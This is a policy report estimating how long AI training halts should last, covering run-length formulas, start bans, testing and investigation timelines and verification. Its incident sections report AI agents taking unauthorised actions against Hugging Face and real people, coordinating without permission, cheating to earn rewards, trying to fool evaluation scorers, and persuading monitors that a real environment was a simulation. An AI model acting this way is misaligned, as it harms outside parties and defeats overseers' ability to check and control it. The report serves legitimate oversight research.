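Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out an upper limit from the speed of technical progress. They imagine a developer who must finish a model by a fixed deadline T and has to choose a starting date S. Starting early gives the chips more time to work. Starting late lets the developer buy better chips and use better algorithms, which it then keeps for the whole run. If the two kinds of improvement together grow at a yearly rate g, the effective compute that each dollar buys is proportional to

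e^(gS) × (T − S).

The first factor is how good the chips and algorithms are on the starting date, and the second is how long the run lasts. Differentiating with respect to S and setting the result to zero gives

e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g.

The best run length is therefore 1/g years. If a run is longer than that, starting it a day later would gain more from better technology than it would lose in training time, so a developer who started later could overtake it by the same deadline.

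The growth rate g is the sum of two natural logarithms, one for each yearly improvement. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computing power a dollar could buy grew 1.32-fold a year, which gives 0.281. For algorithms, they used a 44-fold improvement measured in image recognition over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, which gives 0.541. The sum is 0.822, and 1/0.822 is 1.22 years, or about 15 months.

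Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of algorithmic progress to threefold a year and its hardware estimate to 1.35-fold. The logarithms are now 1.099 and 0.300, so g is 1.399 and the limit falls to 8.6 months. Almost all of the change comes from algorithms. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the length of training runs kept growing 1.4-fold a year, it would reach the 8.6-month limit in about May 2027.

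The limit may already be lower. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. If the growth rate of algorithmic progress had doubled everywhere, algorithms would be improving ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the limit would be 4.8 months, which is shorter than a 165-day run. The ends of METR's range give limits of 6.9 and 3.3 months.

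OpenAI's own perplexity record, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), points to the same conclusion. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That factor of seven should not go into the formula, because larger runs also lower perplexity and the test used only OpenAI's code. But if better methods explain much of the fall, a developer now has more to lose by committing to one method for many months.

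### Whether developers follow the formula

In 2023, a student mentored by Epoch AI researchers tested the formula against 95 past training runs and found that developers had not been choosing run lengths this way. The average run used chips that were two and a half years out of date, which gave it about half the computing power per dollar of the best chips available. Longer runs also got more computing power per dollar, but if developers had been choosing the best length, they would have had little left to gain from training longer.

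The test also exposed problems with the assumptions. New chip designs come out only every year or two, so a developer who waits a few weeks usually doesn't get better hardware. Chips also keep their value after a run ends, so buying them late is cheaper than the formula assumes. In theory, a developer who rents chips should wait until the last moment and then rent an enormous number of them, but nobody can do that in practice. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said progress was too unpredictable for them to plan runs around it.

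The student was more than 95% confident that the formula didn't describe past decisions, but still found most of its upper limits plausible and suggested that, until 2030, the practical limit would be roughly six months. Developers probably care more about how much a model is still improving and what they would lose by releasing it late. The formula is therefore a weak guide to how long a run will last. It is more useful for judging what happens when a halt stretches a run far beyond its planned length, because the methods chosen at the start become more outdated while the chips sit idle.

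### Stopping a run on day 40

If an authority stops a hypothetical 100-day run at the end of day 40, the developer keeps the latest checkpoint and later resumes training with 60 days left. Restarting a large run takes some work, but engineers are used to it. Sevilla and colleagues note that hardware failures kept Meta from training its OPT model for more than a day or two at a time on a cluster of 128 machines. Apart from the time needed to restart, a halt of D days moves the finish to day 100 + D.

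The developer may be able to do better than that by using some of any new chips it receives during the halt to speed up the remaining training, or by abandoning the checkpoint and starting over with better algorithms. The table assumes that the developer's chip supply grows 2.8-fold a year, that the run gets a constant share of the chips, and that algorithms improve threefold a year even during the halt. The 2.8-fold rate comes from a model of AI progress described below.

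| Length of halt | Training can resume after | Finish on the same chips | Finish with added chips | Finish after starting over on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 54 | Day 114 | Day 112 | Day 139 |
| 90 days | Day 130 | Day 190 | Day 177 | Day 198 |
| 180 days | Day 220 | Day 280 | Day 256 | Day 272 |

After 14 days, the developer would resume training. It might still meet its release date, because weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement, according to Epoch AI. But part of that time is spent on testing, and an authority that had just stopped the run for safety reasons should be unhappy if the developer made up the delay by testing less.

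After a 180-day halt, the developer would do better to start over. Algorithms would have improved 1.94-fold since the original start, so a new run could match the full 100 days of old training in about 52 days, while the old run would need another 60. The two choices break even here at a halt of about 130 days, or about 45 days if algorithms improved ninefold a year. The break-even point also depends on when the halt begins. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a developer stopped on day 10 would do better to start over after a halt of only 25 days, while one stopped on day 80 would still do better to resume from its checkpoint after more than a year.

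These figures assume that the old run can't use any of the new methods. Engineers can often change some of the methods when they resume from a checkpoint, which makes the old run worth keeping for longer. A halt that also stopped research would have the same effect. But testers may spend five months establishing that a checkpoint is safe, only for the developer to discard it and start over with a different model. An authority that lifts a long halt should therefore check whether the model it has cleared is the one the developer will go on to train.

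### Banning new starts for 30 days

A ban on starting new training runs may not affect a developer at all. Suppose a laboratory starts one frontier training run every 180 days, and a 30-day ban begins at a time unrelated to its schedule. The chance that a planned start falls within the ban is 30/180, or one in six, and otherwise the laboratory continues as planned.

Even an affected laboratory loses only 15 days on average, because its planned start is equally likely to fall on any day of the ban. If D is the length of the ban and C the time between starts, and D is no longer than C, the average delay over all cases is

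(D/C) × (D/2) = D²/(2C).

The 30-day ban delays the laboratory by an average of 2.5 days. A 90-day ban has an even chance of affecting the laboratory and delays it by an average of 22.5 days, so tripling the length of the ban makes the average delay nine times as long. A ban must last 180 days to be certain of affecting the laboratory, and the average delay is then 90 days.

Real developers may start runs more often than this. Pachocki's record covers 13 OpenAI models over about four years, or roughly one every four months. If OpenAI started a run every 120 days, a 30-day ban would have a one-in-four chance of delaying a run. This is a rough estimate, because the record may leave out some models and the pace has probably varied.

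A short ban would also treat rivals unequally. If five laboratories each started a run every 180 days on unrelated schedules, a 30-day ban would have about a 60% chance of delaying at least one of them, but almost no chance of delaying all five. A delayed laboratory would complain, with reason, that the ban had given a lead to competitors that had started a week earlier. Advance warning would make this worse, because developers that could start earlier would do so, perhaps before finishing their safety checks.

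Anthropic avoided this problem when it postponed its next pretraining run, because it knew when the run was due to start and delayed it from that date. A government could do the same by requiring developers to give notice of each frontier run and delaying each planned start by 30 days. Every developer would lose 30 days, though not all at the same time.

### Why lost days are not lost progress

A developer whose next model arrives 90 days late may have lost less than 90 days of progress. On Denain and Wu's figures, stopping a final run leaves most research compute free for experiments. Researchers can find better algorithms during the halt, and new chips keep arriving. If a developer had planned one model for March and a better one for September, a 90-day halt might delay the first to June but the second only to October, because the second could use what researchers learned in the meantime.

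Growing chip supplies also make lost computing time easier to replace later. If a developer's supply grows 2.8-fold a year, the chips it has a year from now can replace 90 days of today's computing in about 32 days. This assumes that the halt doesn't lead the developer or its lenders to cancel orders. A long halt might well do that, and the resulting delay would continue after training resumed.

An overhang is progress that a developer could make quickly once a restriction ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting compute leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can largely return to where it would have been. Such a return is likely after a narrow halt that left research alone. It is less likely after a halt that also stopped experiments, because some useful discoveries come only from training large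 models.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but, like Scher and colleagues, would also restrict research into better training methods. Without that restriction, unused discoveries would build up into an overhang, and someone could steal them. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained.

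*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pausing and then resuming before the most dangerous period arrives may give people no extra time during that period, or even leave them with less. It recommends limits that an authority can tighten or loosen as it learns more. This concern about early pauses, like Häggström's objection to 14-day waits, matters less for a halt meant to answer a specific question.

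How much progress a halt prevents therefore depends mainly on whether it covers experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that researchers need compute for experiments to improve their algorithms. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. On that view, a halt on all large-scale research would prevent far more progress than a halt on final runs alone. The paper acknowledges that this assumption, which rules out an explosion driven by better software alone, is contestable. If AI systems can make discoveries with little extra compute, stopping chips will slow research less.

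### What one model of AI progress predicts

The AI Futures Project has used a computer model to estimate how long several measures would delay two milestones. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock separately used the group's model to estimate delays to superintelligence.

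| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | SAR | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | SAR | About 2 months | Lifland |
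| 60-to-90-day waiting period | TED-AI | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay lasts three times as long as the 14-day wait but has much less effect, because it happens once and the company's other research continues throughout. Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even an effect of one week would be only a sixth of the delay to the run. Larsen and colleagues suggest another reason to expect a small effect. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to reach SAR through post-training alone, so the next pretraining run may not be essential.

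A waiting period applies to each new model, so the delays add up, but the total is less than the sum of the waits because research continues during each one. Häggström's estimate for six 14-day waits is 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37, because it doesn't account for this research.

The waiting-period estimates assume that developers keep the rule in force the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. Lifland also assumes that the 60-to-90-day version starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A real rule would probably apply only to significant advances and let developers use smaller ones immediately. All of his waiting-period estimates are medians of wide ranges.

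The model also assumes very fast progress. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down, and *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives July 2027 as the group's median for TED-AI. The model's compute supply grows by about 180% a year, whatever happens to AI capabilities. ronbodkin built a variant in which AI improves only slowly at judging whether a promising test result has real value, since that is hard to measure and easy to game. With no slowdown policy, TED-AI arrives in February 2029 in this variant. That one assumption moves the date by about 19 months, far more than any delay in the table, so the differences between the measures are more trustworthy than the exact number of days.

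Restrictions on research compute do better in these estimates, with Larsen and Dean's 15% cap gaining about a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), from the same group, rates a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period's advantages are more long-term. It suggests combining the two if politics allows.

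### When a halt should match the length of a run

A halt on one suspicious run should last as long as testers need to answer the safety question, regardless of the run's length. If they need 30 days to examine a checkpoint, they need 30 days whether the run was going to last 60 days or 200. The run's length affects what the halt costs, and the time already spent on the run affects whether the developer will want to resume, but neither affects how long the examination takes. There is even less reason to base the halt on run length in RL training, because many RL runs have no fixed length.

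Matching the halt to the length of a run makes more sense for a ban on new starts that is meant to affect every developer. The relevant length, though, is the time between starts, which equals the length of a run only if a developer trains its frontier models one after another without a gap. On the published figures for 2025, such a developer would start a run every 90 to 133 days, so a shorter ban could fall between two starts and not affect it. A ban set at the 8.6-month limit would be at least twice as long as these runs require. Delaying each planned start by a fixed number of days would affect every developer without such a long ban, provided that the authority knew about the starts in advance.

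Even a ban as long as a training run could do little to delay dangerous capabilities across the industry if experiments and post-training continue. An authority that wants such a delay should decide which research to restrict before it decides how long to restrict it.

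## How long testing and investigation take

Testers can rerun an existing set of tests on a suspicious model in about a week. Working out why a model did something nobody intended has taken companies and outside investigators more than a month, and they usually haven't fully answered the question. In the timing condition, A is the time for access and E is the time for testing or investigation. Evaluations and incidents from 2025 and 2026 provide rough estimates of both.

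### The steps of an assessment

Before outside testers can start, they need an agreement on what they may see, access to the model or its records, and a secure place to work. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July, but METR's review of them was still only planned a month later, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. METR already knew both companies well, so a new agency might need longer.

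The next step is automated testing, in which a program gives the model many tasks and scores its answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran its biology tests on two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 in eight days in April 2026. More chips let testers do more runs at once, but they don't make a long task much shorter. The test runs behind Anthropic's incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and some of OpenAI's agents ran for days.

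A low score may only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or instructions, so they spend time on elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability. METR's evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which took three weeks and two weeks respectively, included elicitation.

Elicitation can also fail. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270, and excluding them gave 71, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these estimates robust and relied instead on other benchmarks and the general trend. Another week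 of the same tests would hardly have helped, because METR needed tasks on which the model couldn't cheat.

In expert attack testing, or red-teaming, skilled people try to defeat a model's safeguards or make it misbehave. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, did at least two or three days of red-teaming on Claude Opus 4.5 within a one-week window. A Microsoft team of more than 70 experts spent several weeks red-teaming GPT-5, though Microsoft is hardly independent because it is OpenAI's largest investor. In work METR published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

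Trials with human participants take far longer. They test whether a model makes people better at something dangerous, usually by giving one group the model and the internet and another group only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that represent parts of the process of making a virus. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without. Only nine people completed them in total, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Active Site published the results in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, and by then developers had released newer models. An earlier trial by the RAND Corporation gave small teams seven weeks to plan a hypothetical biological attack. It found no significant difference between plans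 made with and without AI.

An authority that orders an emergency halt will rarely have time for a new human trial. It will have to rely on trials of older models, which may understate the danger, or decide without any trial results.

Analysis and review come last, and the gap between the end of testing and publication can be longer than the testing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks ending on 16 March. It published the report nine weeks later, on 19 May. In between, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. Reviewing somebody else's assessment is also slow. METR (2026) published its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May.

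An authority can use test results before they are published. METR had preliminary results on GPT-5 22 days after receiving the first checkpoint, and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after ten days. A halt order could require testers to report privately to officials first, leaving decisions about what to make public until later.

### Which steps can run at the same time

Automated tests, elicitation and expert attacks can all start once testers have the model. If n kinds of testing run side by side and take T₁ to Tₙ days, and combining and checking the results takes C days, then

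E = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) + C.

Suppose automated tests take 8 days, elicitation 21, expert attacks 14 and the final analysis 7. Done one after another, they would take 50 days. If the first three run at the same time and the analysis follows, they take 28. If the authority also adds a 60-day human trial, E rises to 67 days, and hiring more people for the other tests saves no time.

In practice there is less overlap. Experts often don't know what to attack until the automated tests find something odd, and testers may have to design a new experiment after an unexpected result. Some records can come only from the developer, whose staff may be busy containing the same problem.

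Some faults also take time to appear, as annawang argued. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives the example of a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before using its Mythos Preview model more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks involving networks were hard to test in that time.

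### How long outside testers had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long testers had access to models before release, using figures that companies and testers have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research and a person spot-checked the results, so some entries may be wrong. The table shows the entries from 2025 and 2026. Apollo Research is a British group that tests models for deception, and UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.

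| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
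| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

At least in the disclosed cases, testing windows haven't grown along with the models' abilities. UK AISI had less than half as long to test Claude Opus 4.6 as the previous version.

Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. This was a responsible choice, but an agency in the same position would have no finding when the halt ended.

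METR described a different limit after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's bad behaviour fairly easy to spot and took some comfort from that. If a later model misbehaved less, though, METR would worry that training had taught it to evade the monitoring. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't settle whether that has happened, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Extra days of testing without that access wouldn't answer the question.

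These figures are better evidence of how much time companies allowed than of how much testers needed. Most of the testing periods ended because a release date was near. An emergency halt has no release date, but its expiry date can put testers under the same pressure.

### How much time the rules allow

The European Union's code of practice sets a minimum of 20 business days, which would give testers four calendar weeks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for AI evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for "substantially novel systems". In the table, only METR's access to GPT-5 could have lasted that long, and only if it continued until release day, which is unclear.

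The US government has a window of similar length, on different terms. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers submit frontier models to federal agencies for review. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that they may do so up to 30 days before releasing a model to "trusted partners", who get it before the public does. Officials had considered making the reviews mandatory but dropped the idea. O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that some in the industry had expected the government to get a longer window.

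Thirty days is about 21 business days, so the American maximum nearly equals the European minimum. A developer could submit a model five days before release, or not at all, and still comply with the American order. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would require reviews and have the Energy Department run them.

Both windows were designed for finished models, and neither includes time to explain an incident. Officials who copied them into a halt order would have time for a reasonable round of testing, but two incidents from July 2026 show that an investigation can take much longer.

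### The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during cybersecurity evaluations had coordinated with one another without permission, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | A model in training shows the earliest related behaviour that OpenAI later identified |
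| About 26 May | An internal team notices some of the behaviour |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to an evaluation, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
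| 19 July | A new alert starts OpenAI's main investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the Hugging Face break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood Research agree terms for an outside investigation |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

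OpenAI noticed the activity eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began and 72 days after the earliest warning sign in training. Axios reported the missed warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face had noticed the intruders first, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the company didn't know where they came from when it announced the break-in.

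The interruption from 5 to 7 July was in effect a two-day halt, and it ended too soon. OpenAI's staff closed the weakness they had found, tightened access and restarted the evaluations, but on 8 July the agents reached the internet again by another route. The staff had had time to repair the fault but not to understand the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the agents' communication or understand its importance, although an internal team had seen some of it in May. A longer halt might also have failed unless somebody had passed on what that team saw.

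After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took one day to connect its models to the break-in and 38 days to publish a full account of the causes. The facts of the attack came out sooner than its causes. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on what happened to its systems, while OpenAI had added only seven bullet points to its first announcement, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI eventually identified four patterns behind the models' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Some of its evidence came from the evaluation's 898 tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of them before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main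 model, and that the training had reinforced it. Findings like these require searching old training records, which an outside tester with access only to the finished model could not have done.

The outside investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, because the first sets of records were incomplete. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 records of agents' reasoning and actions, and on the third OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196. Wijk and colleagues significantly revised their report after each return visit. If their deadline had come after the first visit, officials would have had to base their decision on a noticeably worse account.

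The two reports of 26 August also differ about the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises that the agents wanted to find solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their work, so that they could fool it. OpenAI also mentions this reason, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. But the motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would do little to stop a model that is trying to deceive the scorer.

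Much remained unknown after those 38 days. The outside investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI was still reviewing why the early signals hadn't led to a faster response. An agency deciding whether training could safely resume would have wanted answers to most of these questions.

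### The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

In the British incident, AI agents in a hacking exercise took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25–28 July | Agents take the unauthorised actions |
| 28 July | Monitoring flags unusual traffic, and staff stop every run within an hour |
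| 4 August | The institute discloses the incident and its early view of the causes |
| October | The institute and Anthropic publish studies of the model's behaviour |

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise on seven models. Staff found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) dates the public statement to 4 August, a week after the alert.

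The institute reached its first explanation quickly because it had run the exercise itself. It had the records from the start, so A was zero, and it had only 122 runs to examine. It blamed the model's persistence, a hard task that was sometimes misconfigured, open internet access, and the lack of an instruction to leave outsiders alone. It admitted that the misconfiguration didn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

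On 4 August the institute couldn't say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. It was still working out the scope of an independent review with METR. It had also begun searching its archive for similar cases, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute had scanned around 40,000 old records by then.

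The institute published part of the answer in October, at least nine weeks after the alert, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when they asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. So a mistaken belief that the target was fictional probably doesn't explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say they were being tested, which makes it hard to tell how much their behaviour had really improved.

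### When the first explanation is wrong

Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents is a reason not to end a halt on the first plausible explanation. On 30 July the company described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. It thought these were closer to operational failures, because a faulty setup had left the models connected to the internet and they seemed to believe they were in a simulation.

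Anthropic (2026) later withdrew much of that reading in a longer assessment. Its researchers had reconstructed the incidents, changed the evidence the models saw, and checked whether they acted differently. Mythos 5 continued its harmful actions even when the changes made it more likely to acknowledge that real people could suffer, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It searched its training data for the origin of this habit and found no single root cause.

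The first search, in which Anthropic used AI agents to scan about 141,000 records, had also missed a case. In August, while preparing material for METR, the company found another set of records that belonged in the search. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

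METR's agreement to investigate these four incidents runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Eight weeks is probably the best available estimate of how long experienced outside investigators expect to need when they can see almost everything, though they wanted the option to continue.

### Embedded evaluators and AI-run tests

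Evaluators who already work inside a company can bring A close to zero. They can also shorten the start of an investigation, because they know which records exist, which engineer to ask and what normal behaviour looks like there. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues for assessing a whole company periodically instead of testing one model at each release. In an emergency, an authority could start from the latest assessment.

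Embedding does little to shorten the tests themselves, and it can make evaluators less independent. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement in the Frontier Risk Report. For example, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Companies could also leave the exercise without anyone announcing it. A law that guaranteed access would reduce this dependence, because evaluators would no longer need a company's goodwill to keep working there.

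AI saves the most time on reading. Wijk and colleagues had to analyse roughly 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' messages. They spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on AI agents to do this, and judged that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without them.

The AI agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and produced well over a thousand pages that were often hard to follow. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. Similarly, when Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning persuaded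 them that the environment was a simulation.

Newer models will probably make fewer of these errors, but people still have to check any finding that could end a halt. AI can cut the first pass through the evidence from months to days, but it shortens the final check much less, especially when the AI doing the analysis might share the fault under investigation.

### Realistic ranges for A and E

The ranges below are estimates that combine the cases above. They exclude the time needed for repairs and for officials to decide. They also assume a cooperative developer, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely were. With a hostile developer, A could take well over five weeks.

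A two-week halt is long enough to rerun existing tests if evaluators already work inside the company and officials decide quickly. If outside evaluators have to negotiate access and then explain an unexpected behaviour, those two steps together take 6 to 18 weeks.

| Part | Situation | Realistic range | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Evaluators already work inside the company | 0–2 days | The British institute, which held its own records, began within minutes |
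| A | Outside testers need a new agreement | 1–5 weeks | 8 days at OpenAI, more than a month at Anthropic |
| E | Rerun an existing set of tests | 1–2 weeks | SecureBio's 8 days with GPT-5.5 |
| E | Measure a model's full ability, with expert attackers | 3–6 weeks | METR's 3 weeks with GPT-5, the EU's minimum of 20 business days |
| E | Explain unexpected behaviour | 5–13 weeks, perhaps without a firm answer | 38 days at OpenAI, METR's 8-week agreement with Anthropic, at least 9 weeks at the British institute |
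| E | Run a new trial with human participants | 3–8 months | Active Site's trial, from June 2025 to publication in February 2026 |

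## How long verification takes and whether a shorter halt means anything

Investigators can spend months examining a halted model, but the halt protects nobody if its developer or a rival keeps training in secret. Governments would need perhaps a few weeks to confirm that known data centres have stopped training, and years to build a full monitoring system. Nobody knows how long they would need to find a training run on hidden chips. If a halt ends before any of this work is finished, it is reasonable to question what the halt achieved.

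The problem is fairly mild when a government halts one company on its own territory, because officials can demand records and enter buildings under national law. It is much worse between rival states, which must prove their compliance to each other without revealing military or commercial secrets.

### Building a monitoring system

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They assumed difficult conditions, such as developers who can spread a training run over many small sites. They rated agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies only "maybe" verifiable after the same five years.

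Much of the work on verification is on hardware that can show what a chip is doing without revealing the model or the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Without much more research, a determined state could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors.

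Some of the verification hardware may not take long to build. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) estimates that a demonstration model of a secure network device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But installing thousands of devices that two rival governments trust would take much more work. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that the verification technology for Plan A would take one to two years to develop.

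| Part of the system | Time needed | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections and chip counts | Could start at once, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps as little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| Plan A's verification technology | 1–2 years | *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* |
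| New features inside chips | Several years before enough new chips are in use | Harack and colleagues |

Inspections are the only measure in the table that would be ready during a two-week halt, and probably the only one during a three-month halt. Without hardware already in place, governments would have to rely on people to verify the halt. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

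AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple verification methods would be enough. A lab could give inspectors read-only access to its logs and internal messages, which AI agents could search for signs of a violation. Inspectors could also work on site and question employees. These checks could begin within days at a lab that agreed to them, and would make an unapproved run there hard to hide. But an analysis in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, warns that each increase in assurance may expose valuable secrets. The methods available now are also among the most intrusive, so they suit a government checking its own companies better than they suit the United States and China checking each other.

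### Confirming that known data centres have stopped

When inspectors visit a declared data centre to count its chips, they can also install cameras so that nobody moves the chips unnoticed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that physical inspection takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. If 20 teams had to visit 100 large sites and spent three days at each, they would need 15 days, and a 14-day halt would expire before they finished. With 50 teams they would need six. (These figures are invented, but a government could make the same calculation for its own list of sites.)

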